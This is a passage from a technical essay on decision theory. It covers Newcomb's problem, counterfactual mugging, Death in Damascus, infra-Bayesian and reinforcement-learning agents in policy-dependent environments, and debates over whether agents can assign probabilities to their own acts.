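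Demski defends the advice in Bomb by evaluating it from before the agent looked. Let v be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as death. Taking the left box even when it contains a bomb loses v once in 10^24 cases, while taking the right box loses $100 almost every time. The first procedure is better on average unless v exceeds $10^26. Demski compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about an excellent bet after losing it. But a gambler who has lost can no longer avoid the loss, whereas the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box. His defence therefore requires her to choose by the odds she faced before looking, despite what she has since seen, and one-boxing when both boxes are transparent requires the same.

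MacAskill prefers to evaluate acts and dispositions separately, each by its effects. On this view, taking the right-hand box is the rational act, even if it would have been better to have a disposition to take the left-hand one. Demski replies that we can also evaluate a procedure's output for a given input, and that "left" is the better output by MacAskill's own standard. Both evaluations can be correct, but an agent who sees the bomb can follow only one.

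## Letting the environment depend on the agent's policy

In Savage's framework, two agents who perform the same act in the same state always get the same result. This fails if a predictor has examined the agent's policy, which assigns an act, or probabilities over acts, to each possible observation. Functional decision theory deals with such predictors by changing what the agent evaluates. Another approach changes the model of the environment so that outcomes depend on her policy as well as her acts.

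An environment may need to depend on the agent's policy even when it contains no predictor. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give the example of a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The trial might well favour careful driving, because the reduction in accidents outweighs the extra travel time. But if thousands of these cars always drove carefully, other drivers would find out and cut them off, which would make trips longer still and remove some of the safety benefit. The trial measures the value of a careful act, which is a poor guide to the value of a careful policy. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement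 Learning*, go further by letting the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

### Sequential versions of EDT and CDT

The difference between acts and policies matters most when an agent acts, observes something and then acts again. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to this setting. In its model, a hidden state, such as the contents of the opaque box, may influence both the agent's acts and her observations. Suppose that, after the history h, she is considering the act a as the next step of a policy. She can assign a probability to her next observation e in three ways.

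Action-evidential: P(e | h and a)

Policy-evidential: P(e | h and a, and she follows the policy afterwards)

Causal: P(e | h and do(a))

Each theory weights utilities by these probabilities, step by step, until the end of the agent's life. Each also requires time consistency, which means she may adopt only a plan she will still want to carry out at every later step.

EDT has two versions, because an evidentialist can treat either her next act or her whole policy as evidence, but CDT has only one. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all of an agent's future acts gives the next observation the same probability as intervening on the next act alone, because later interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state. The result doesn't apply to updateless CDT, because its graph has an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the forecast, whereas in their model nothing the agent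 sets can influence the hidden state.

The versions differ when the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor's accuracy is 0.99 whether or not she looks. Everitt and colleagues calculate the values in dollars.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
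| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

In the first row, the action-evidential agent expects a full box with probability 0.5, because looking is no evidence about the contents and her later choice adds no evidence beyond what she has already seen. The policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on her policy of one-boxing whatever she sees, which makes a full box 99% likely.

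However, she can't carry out that plan. Once she sees whether the box holds the million or nothing, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under all three theories. The only time-consistent plan that includes looking is therefore to look and take both boxes. Both evidential agents refuse to look, even though looking is free. On these figures, the action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid seeing the contents, and the policy-evidential agent up to $979,000.

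A causal agent is indifferent to looking, but she will pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction. Suppose an agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that makes her pay $2,000 if she two-boxes. The causal agent signs because the contract makes one-boxing her better act, which causes the predictor to fill the box. She expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. The evidential agents decline because they would one-box anyway.

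### Transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, the agent can't avoid looking. Suppose the predictor puts in the million if and only if he expects her to one-box on seeing it, and he is right with probability R = 0.99. If she finds the box empty, she takes both boxes. Her policy for a full box is then worth

one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

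Under EDT, she prefers the first policy by $979,010 before she looks. But if she then sees the million, the probability of a full box is 1 whatever she does, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000. Updating on what she sees therefore leads her to abandon the policy she preferred beforehand. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen this, so she will usually find the box empty.

The counterfactual mugging problem isolates this effect. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000 only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, she loses $100 by paying and gains nothing.

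Whether she should still pay depends, as in MacAskill's Bomb case, on whether her choice should be judged by the odds she faced before looking or by what she has since seen. An agent who wants to keep to her earlier policy can either be updateless or keep updating but change how she does it.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

Everitt and colleagues give their agents an accurate model of the environment, whereas Bell and colleagues study agents that have to learn from rewards, in a setting they call a Newcomblike decision process. This process has a finite set of states (situations the agent can recognise) and a finite set of acts. One function gives the probabilities of the next state and another gives the reward. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, both functions depend only on the states and the act. In a Newcomblike decision process, they may also depend on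 the agent's policy.

Newcomb's problem needs only one state. Let p be the probability that the policy one-boxes, and suppose the predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability. The expected rewards are

one-boxing: pM

two-boxing: pM + T

the policy as a whole: p × pM + (1 − p) × (pM + T) = pM + (1 − p)T.

For any fixed policy, two-boxing pays T more than one-boxing, as the two-boxer says. But the value of the policy rises with p and is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

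Many learning programs estimate the reward for each act, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally try another. If such a program nearly always one-boxes, the predictor cannot foresee its experiments with two-boxing, so they nearly always pay M + T and the program switches. The predictor then begins to leave the box empty, which lowers the reward for both acts, but two-boxing still pays T more. The program can therefore settle on two-boxing and earn T per round.

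Bell and colleagues prove that a program can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges and, in the long run, it almost always chooses the act with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box with certainty, so these programs can't converge to the best policy.

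They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a program may never reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death predicts her policy and waits in the city where he expects to find her. Choosing each city with probability 0.5 is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A program that always gives most of its probability to a single act can never settle on that policy. In another experiment, programs played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copied their probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. The programs kept switching between moves, in cycles that kept getting longer.

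The result about Newcomb's problem depends on two conditions. First, the program must keep experimenting. If it stops, the acts it continues to take need only be equally good, so a program that one-boxed early on could keep doing so. Second, the predictor must forecast the policy, not the act. If he can foresee even the experiments with an accuracy of 0.99, the average reward for each act will match its expected utility under EDT, and the program will learn to one-box. This is why the bounded inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues one-box against a perfect predictor. Whether learning from experience favours one box or two therefore depends on how much of the agent's randomness the predictor can foresee.

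### Infra-Bayesianism

A standard Bayesian learner assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. An agent who is part of the environment can hardly have such a hypothesis, especially if the environment contains a predictor more complex than she is. Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. The agent evaluates each policy by its lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. Diffractor and Kosoy call whatever selects the worst distribution "Murphy".

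To keep updating from undoing the best policy, each member also needs a scale λ and an offset b. If μ is its probability measure and U is the agent's utility, the member gives a policy the value

λ × E[U under μ] + b.

At first λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent observes an event, she keeps only the part of μ in which the event happens, without scaling it back up to a total of 1. She then adds to b the utility she expected from the branches the observation excluded. Afterwards she rescales the whole set together, which doesn't change how she ranks her options.

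Diffractor and Kosoy illustrate this with an agent who sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". She is in one of two environments. In the first, she gets 1 for naming the side that is showing and 0 otherwise. In the second, she gets 0.5 on tails whatever she says, while on heads she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best policy to choose in advance is to always say "tails", which yields 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Always naming the side that is showing yields 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second, so its worst case is lower.

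Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent discards the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and she has no reason to keep to her policy. If she stores the value of that branch, she gets the sums below. The first number in each comes from the heads branch, at half weight, and the second is the offset.

| | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
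|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

She says "tails", as she had planned.

Modelling a predictor requires one more device, which Diffractor and Kosoy call the Nirvana trick. The set contains a separate environment for each policy the predictor might have expected. If the agent ever departs from the expected policy, her reward is infinite. Murphy selects the environment to minimise her reward, so he never selects one in which the prediction turns out wrong.

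| | One-boxing expected, box full | Two-boxing expected, box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | M | infinite | M |
| Two-box | infinite | T | T |

The agent one-boxes. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, an informal introduction, its author accepts that the method matches EDT here for an agent certain that the predictor never errs. The two differ in counterfactual mugging. After heads, the offset is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 in the environment where the predictor expected the agent to pay, and zero in the one where he expected a refusal. Paying is therefore worth $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 in the worst case, and refusing is worth nothing, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays. EDT refuses because it drops the tails branch.

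*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* sets out a newer version that replaces infinite rewards with missing probability. If the agent departs from the predicted policy, the model treats this as a logical contradiction and removes that branch's probability. The calculation uses losses instead of rewards, so a missing branch adds no loss, and Murphy again avoids it.

Transparent boxes are harder for this method, because Murphy can choose a wrong prediction about a situation that never occurs. Suppose the agent's policy is to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty. Murphy can select an environment where the predictor expected her to two-box in both cases. The box is then empty and she two-boxes, as predicted. The predictor was wrong about what she would do with a full box, but no contradiction arises because she never sees one. Her policy guarantees her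 only $1,000, the same as always two-boxing.

Repetition can remove this difficulty if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake. A full box will eventually appear, and the agent will contradict the false prediction by one-boxing. If Murphy uses that prediction in more than a small share of a long series of rounds, Murphy loses nearly all the probability, so one-boxing on a full box does better in the long run.

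### The 2026 implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, turned the theory into a working program for simple decision problems. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The program compares policies that one-box with different probabilities p. If the predictor's accuracy is α, he predicts one-boxing with probability

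q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The predictor acts as if he read the policy with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise tossed a coin. A perfect predictor has q = p, and one who only guesses has q = 0.5.

The opaque box contributes $10 with probability q, and the transparent box contributes $1 whenever the program two-boxes. The expected reward is therefore

10q + (1 − p) = p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

The expected reward increases with p when 20α exceeds 11, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best when it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy yields $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program switched at this point and earned the best possible reward. The threshold is the familiar (M + T)/(2M), with M = 10 and T = 1, so EDT would switch at the same accuracy.

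Worst-case reasoning contributes nothing to this result, because the set contains only one measure and the worst case is therefore the ordinary expected value. Aryal and colleagues give the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and note that it has nothing left to learn. Any expected-utility maximiser that compared policies with the same formula would make the same choices. Aryal and colleagues maintain that their program one-boxes for the correct reason and that EDT does not. But the program didn't learn that the prediction depends on its policy, because the programmers supplied the formula for q.

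Pessimism alone would favour two-boxing. In the original full/empty table, the worst result of one-boxing is nothing and the worst result of two-boxing is T. The Nirvana trick reverses this preference by making wrong predictions irrelevant. An agent who assumed the best case would also compare M with T, and so one-box, if wrong predictions were infinitely bad.

Worst-case reasoning would matter if the program didn't know the predictor's accuracy. Suppose it knows only that α is between 0.5 and 1. If p is above 0.5, the worst accuracy is 0.5 and the expected reward is 6 − p. If p is below 0.5, the worst accuracy is 1 and the expected reward is 1 + 9p. The safest policy is therefore to one-box with probability 0.5, which has an expected reward of $5.50 whatever the accuracy. A Bayesian who considered every accuracy in the range equally likely would always one-box and expect $7.50.

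Another of their experiments shows the benefit and drawback of this caution. A program repeatedly chooses between two levers, and in dangerous worlds the lever that usually pays better sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were dangerous, a Bayesian program built on the assumption that 1% were had a catastrophe rate of 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian program. When only 1% were dangerous, the infra-Bayesian program typically fell 39.6 short of the best possible total, while a Bayesian program with the correct figure fell only 0.4 short.

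### Games in which others' choices are not fixed

Bell and colleagues point out that in a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy as the agent, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing her strategy while the other's stayed the same. Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) drops the assumption that the other's strategy would stay the same.

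Fourny begins with Newcomb's problem. Like causal decision theorists, he uses counterfactuals, but he assumes that the prediction would have been right whichever choice the agent made. This puts all the probability on the state (M, T), in which the box is full if she one-boxes and empty if she two-boxes, so one-boxing is worth M and two-boxing is worth T. EDT gives the same values when the predictor is perfect. Fourny considers his theory distinct from EDT because counterfactual dependence, unlike correlation, need not be symmetric. He follows the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy in holding that a prediction can depend counterfactually on a choice that doesn't cause it. A causal decision theorist would call this backtracking and reject it.

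For games, Fourny assumes that in every possible world the players are rational and correctly predict one another. In his Prisoners' Dilemma, the players reason by elimination. A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

1. Either player can guarantee herself at least 1 by defecting. A player who foresaw that she would get 0 would therefore not cooperate, which rules out both outcomes where only one player defects.
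2. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. A player who foresaw mutual defection would do better to cooperate, which rules out mutual defection.

Only mutual cooperation is left. Unlike the argument about psychological twins, this reasoning doesn't require the players to be alike. In another of Fourny's games, one player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

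| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is F and C, with payoffs of 5 and 6. The row player can guarantee herself 5 by choosing F, and the column player can guarantee himself 3 by choosing C. Only three outcomes give both players at least these amounts: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Once the others are ruled out, the row player can be sure of 6 by choosing D, and the column player can be sure of 8 by choosing A. Only (6, 8) meets both new minimums, and both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium.

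Fourny calls an outcome that survives every round a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. He proves that a game in which no player is indifferent between any two outcomes has at most one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for every player. But some games have none. Suppose two friends want above all to meet, but each prefers a different café. Once they have ruled out the outcomes where they fail to meet, each can be sure of meeting at her favourite café by going there. Meeting at either café then gives one of them less than she could secure, so the procedure eliminates both outcomes.

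Fourny also notes that players will reach the equilibrium if they believe that everyone predicts everyone else correctly, even if that belief is false. This extends the theory to ordinary people, but a false belief can hurt them. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a player who holds this belief will cooperate, and she will get 0 if the other player reasons in Nash's way and defects.

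## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to her own acts

When a predictor reads an agent's policy, the probability p of one-boxing is a feature of the policy. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent who is still making up her mind can also have a degree of confidence that she will one-box. Savage's framework gives acts no probabilities, while Jeffrey's gives one to every act.

CDT seems to avoid the question, because it weights outcomes by the probabilities of states. But if the agent is inclined to one-box with probability p, her probability that the opaque box is full is

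q = Rp + (1 − R)(1 − p),

and the formula also works in reverse:

p = (q − (1 − R)) / (2R − 1).

If R = 0.99, an agent who assigns probability 0.3 to the box being full must assign probability 0.29 / 0.98, or about 0.30, to her one-boxing. A causal decision theorist who accepts R and assigns a value to q is therefore also assigning a probability to her own act.

Rabinowicz points out in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that conditional probabilities alone can have the same effect. Suppose a player faces the predictor who expected 10 of 1,000 players to one-box and 990 to two-box, and was right about 90% of each group. If she adopts his record as her own probabilities, both for each prediction given each choice and for each choice given each prediction, she must assign a probability of 0.108 to one-boxing.

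### Betting on one's own choice

Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In its weak form, it says that an agent who is still choosing can't be certain which option she will take. In its strong form, it says that she can't assign any probabilities to her options. Wolfgang Spohn argued for the strong form in 1977, and Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends it with an argument about bets. Suppose an agent prefers two-boxing, and a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays $100 if she two-boxes.

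1. If her probability for two-boxing works like her other probabilities, it equals the highest price she would pay for the bet, divided by $100.
2. She now has four options, because she can combine either choice of boxes with taking or refusing the bet.
3. If the bet costs $99, taking both boxes and the bet earns her $1 more than taking both boxes alone. She gains at any price below $100 and loses nothing at $100.
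4. Her probability for two-boxing is therefore 1.
5. By the weak thesis, an act that she is certain she won't perform isn't one of her options, so she can't choose to one-box.
6. Her only option is the one she prefers, which leaves a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

Levi sees no contradiction in the last step, but calls it "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He avoids it by denying that the agent has a probability of this kind. She could still have some other degree of confidence about what she will do, but he thinks it would be useless in deliberation.

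Spohn argues that the odds at which an agent would bet on her own act don't reveal a probability for it. A bet on the weather is attractive if its price is low enough relative to its prize, whereas a bet on her own act is attractive if the net gain is large enough to make the act worth performing. Suppose a causal decision theorist can pay $2,000 for a bet that pays $3,500 if she one-boxes. The $1,500 gain exceeds the $1,000 she would give up by one-boxing, so she should take the bet and one-box. A bet that costs $1,000 and pays $1,750 has the same odds, but its $750 gain is too small, so she should refuse it. No ratio of price to prize therefore separates the bets she should take from those she should refuse.

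Rabinowicz replies to Spohn that betting on an act differs from deciding to perform it. The agent should take the first bet only if she is sure that she would then one-box, and the weak thesis rules out her being sure of her own rational choices. He argues against Levi that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. For example, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi answers that an agent who chooses the act and the bet together controls both, so she doesn't doubt that she will do both. If she can't control the act, she may well have a probability for it, but then she isn't deliberating about it.

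Levi is right that the offer creates a single combined choice, but that is also why the price she would pay reveals so little about her earlier confidence. Rabinowicz grants that acts under deliberation have no betting rates, because offering the bet can change the probability it was supposed to measure. He concludes that betting is a poor measure of belief in such cases. He also describes an arrangement that wouldn't affect her motives, in which she agrees to either buy or sell, at a fixed price, a bet that pays $100 if she one-boxes, with no idea which the other party will demand. If her probability is 0.3 and the price is $40, buying would lose her $10 on average and selling would gain her $10. An agent who judges by the worst case would accept only a price of $30, which reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that an agent would rarely know so little about the other party's demand.

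Joyce's representation theorem suggests a simpler measure. The agent compares how likely she thinks she is to one-box with how likely she thinks a coin is to land heads, without needing a bet. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Joyce therefore objects that Levi's arguments rely on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

### What such probabilities are for

Spohn has another argument, which doesn't mention bets. An agent chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so a probability for the act has no role in her decision. Rabinowicz thinks the probability can have a role, since the agent can save effort by giving little thought to an unattractive option she is unlikely to take. She may also have had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, and starting to deliberate is no reason to discard it.

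Joyce agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always a bad argument. He uses act probabilities to explain how an agent sees her acts as under her control. On his account, her confidence that she will decide on an act rises and falls with how good the act looks. Because her beliefs about her own decisions tend to be self-fulfilling, this isn't wishful thinking, and she may ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce uses this point against Jeffrey's later view that Newcomb's problem is not a genuine decision problem. He argues that if a deliberating agent can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states, she is free to choose, and the problem remains a counterexample to EDT.

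The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that denying that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts would damage the foundations of Bayesian reasoning. In one example, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying either, although anyone watching him can. His probabilities would also vanish when he began to deliberate and reappear when he finished, whereas Bayesians hold that probabilities should change only in response to evidence.

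Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019) replies that such gaps are common, because real people take time to revise their beliefs. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now pacing the garden. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she has not yet arrived at a new figure.

The companion paper *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) argues that the dispute is largely verbal. Ramsey defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept, so an agent has no degree of belief about whether she will accept the gamble now in front of her. Joyce counts a developing intention as partly a belief, and Ramsey does not, but both think that the agent makes the proposition about her act true instead of discovering whether it is true. This may well settle how to use the word "belief", but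 it leaves open whether a causal decision theorist should put p, whatever she calls it, into the formula for q.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's probability p of one-boxing affects what a causal decision theorist expects to receive, but not what she should do, because she always values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing. Suppose the predictor's reliability R is 0.99 and she starts out undecided. The probability q that the box is full is then 0.5, and she values two-boxing at $501,000. As she leans towards two-boxing and p falls to 0.1, q falls to 0.108 and the value of two-boxing to $109,000. Once she is certain to two-box, q is 0.01 and two-boxing is worth $11,000, the same as under EDT. These values change only because she has learned what she is going to do.

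In the Death in Damascus problem, however, her inclination affects which act is better. In the version in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023), survival is worth 10 to the agent, death is worth 0, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1 from the payoff.

| The agent's choice | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 |
| Flee | −1 | 9 |

Let f be the agent's probability of fleeing. If Death's prediction is right with probability 0.99 whichever she chooses, her probability x that he is in Aleppo is

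x = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f.

Under CDT, staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9(1 − x) − x, or 9 − 10x.

| Probability of fleeing, f | Probability that Death is in Aleppo, x | CDT: stay | CDT: flee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

If she is sure that she will stay, fleeing looks better by 8.8, and if she is sure that she will flee, staying looks better by 10.8. The two acts are equally good only when x = 0.45, which requires f = 0.44 / 0.98, or about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, but that doesn't follow from these payoffs and an accuracy of 0.99.) EDT doesn't have this difficulty. It values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, so it recommends staying and avoiding the journey.

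Causal decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do. Gibbard and Harper accept that neither act is stable. Joyce thinks the agent should decide only after taking into account everything she can learn by deliberating, which leads her to the balance point. If she has a suitable random device, she can then choose to flee with that probability. Otherwise she is undecided, and either act is permissible. Armendt allows her to stop earlier if deliberating has significant drawbacks, and an agent who stopped at f = 0.5 would stay. The advice therefore depends on how inclined she is to flee and when she stops deliberating, as well as on her payoffs and Death's accuracy.

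The balance point is not reassuring either, because the agent values both acts at 4.5 there but believes she will almost certainly meet Death whichever one she performs.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey tried to keep his own framework and still recommend two-boxing. He proposed that an agent should evaluate her acts as she expects to evaluate them once she has decided. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the assumption that she has decided on it. To apply this test, she has to separate deciding from acting and allow that she might decide to take one box and then take both.

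Suppose the predictor forecasts her decision. If she has decided to one-box, the box is full with probability 0.99 whichever act she then performs, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable. If she has decided to two-box, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Armendt's theory gives the same figures under each hypothesis about her choice, but Jeffrey obtains them from conditional probabilities, without using causal notions.

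The result of the test depends on what the predictor can foresee. If he can foresee slips of the hand as well as decisions, then an agent who decides to one-box but reaches for both boxes will probably find the opaque one empty. Given that she has decided to one-box, two-boxing is then worth only $11,000, so one-boxing becomes ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing passes the test, because once she has decided on one, the other looks better.

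### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that self-knowledge removes the correlation between act and state. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. Real agents have no such tickle, but Eells argued that whatever makes a rational agent predictable can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and that she can find out what those are.

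Let B be a full description of them, and suppose that

P(full | one-box and B) = P(full | two-box and B) = t.

EDT then values one-boxing at tM and two-boxing at tM + T, so it agrees with CDT. This case violates Neal's condition that R must still apply given everything the participant knows, because the prediction is correct with probability t if she one-boxes and 1 − t if she two-boxes. Both can equal R only if the predictor does no better than chance. If Eells is right, no fully self-aware rational agent can meet Neal's conditions.

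Lewis accepted that conclusion but thought it left the question open for everyone else. People may not know exactly how strong their desires are, and something besides their beliefs and desires may influence what they do, but they still need advice. Huttegger answers that the aim is to compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, and that an agent with limited self-knowledge may have just as much trouble applying CDT.

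### Deliberation that breaks the correlation

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent acquires this self-knowledge. Brian Skyrms supplied a model in which the agent's inclination moves towards whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. In his model of evidential deliberation, the difference between P(full | one-box) and P(full | two-box) shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act. Under EDT, one-boxing has the higher expected utility when this difference exceeds T/M, or 0.001.

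An undecided agent therefore starts to lean towards one-boxing. As she becomes more certain, the gap narrows, and she stops when it reaches 0.001 because the two acts are then equally good. Suppose, for example, that the gap is 0.98 × 4p(1 − p), where p is her probability of two-boxing. The gap is then 0.98 when she is undecided and zero when she is certain, and she stops when p is about 1 in 3,900. She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she was almost certain of it at the start. Skyrms concluded that the tickle defence doesn't reliably bring EDT into agreement with CDT.

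Eells responded by giving the agent an urge to reach a decision. Huttegger objects that this adds something to EDT that isn't part of the agent's preferences. He instead changes Skyrms's assumption about the gap, so that it closes because the agent keeps learning about herself, whether or not she is close to a decision. He keeps Skyrms's rule for the inclination and adds the conditions that the two conditional probabilities move towards each other and that, once equal, they stay equal.

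Suppose the gap starts at 0.98 and halves every minute. The agent leans further towards one-boxing for almost ten minutes. The gap then falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better act under EDT, and her inclination reverses. In Skyrms's model she would stop where the two acts were equally good, but here she keeps learning about herself and ends up certain that she will two-box. What she then expects to find in the box depends on further assumptions.

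This result requires what Huttegger calls integrity, which means the agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. It can fail if she thinks the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover herself. With Newcomb's usual payoffs, deliberation has to reduce the gap from 0.98 to below 0.001 before EDT recommends two-boxing. If self-knowledge removed 99% of the correlation, EDT would still recommend one-boxing.

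Khan shows that the reconciliation doesn't extend easily to Death in Damascus. Let u be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays, and v the probability that he is there if she flees. EDT values staying at 10u and fleeing at 9 − 10v, so it recommends staying when

u + v > 0.9.

The comparison here depends on the sum of two probabilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on their difference, which deliberation reduces. In the version of the model that Khan finds most plausible, u and v move towards each other at the same rate, so their sum stays the same. With an accuracy of 0.99, u starts at 0.01 and v at 0.99, and both end at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the evidential deliberator becomes certain that she will stay, while the causal deliberator is still undecided at f = 0.449. Other paths could bring the two deliberators into agreement, but Khan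 thinks the necessary assumptions look forced.

But the evidential deliberator's final beliefs are odd. She is certain that she will stay and knows that Death is an excellent predictor, yet she gives him only an even chance of being in Damascus. If she also adjusted x to match her inclination, as the causal deliberator does, the two would agree, because both would set x to 0.01 + 0.98f. Huttegger's conditions allow this adjustment but don't require it.

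### Spohn's reflexive theory

Spohn's reflexive decision theory, published in 2012, takes self-knowledge into account in a different way. It includes the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions from which she acts, in her own causal model. In the structural equation model of Newcomb's problem, D can represent this situation. Ordinary CDT cuts the link between D and the act, but a reflexive agent keeps it and asks which decision situation would be best. This gives the same values as FDT, so Spohn concludes that causal decision theorists should one-box.

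Neal objects that people can reconsider. An agent may have been inclined to take one box when the predictor examined her, but she can think again in front of the boxes, and her decision then won't change what they contain. The objection is persuasive if the predictor saw only her first inclination. If R is 0.99, though, he must also have foreseen most changes of mind, and agents who reconsider and take both boxes will usually find the opaque box empty. Spohn can therefore explain why it is better to be an agent who still takes one box after reconsidering. He still has to explain why she should evaluate the whole decision situation when she can now affect only her act.

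### Which foundations depend on act probabilities

Levi thinks that if deliberating agents can't have probabilities for their own acts, Jeffrey's theory is unacceptable as a logic of decision, and so is CDT wherever it conflicts with Jeffrey's theory. Savage's framework would survive, as would Fishburn's, which needs only the probabilities of consequences given each act. Part of game theory would also be at risk, because Robert Aumann's argument that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium assumes that each player has a prior probability for every combination of the players' acts, including her own.

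Rabinowicz thinks that EDT can survive in a weaker form. If conditional probabilities are basic, an agent can accept R = 0.99 without having any p, and her expected utilities are still $990,000 and $11,000. But Bolker's theorem can't survive unchanged, because it requires a complete ranking of propositions. The value of "I one-box or I two-box" is

p × $990,000 + (1 − p) × $11,000,

so without p the agent can't say how that disjunction compares with, for example, a certain $500,000.

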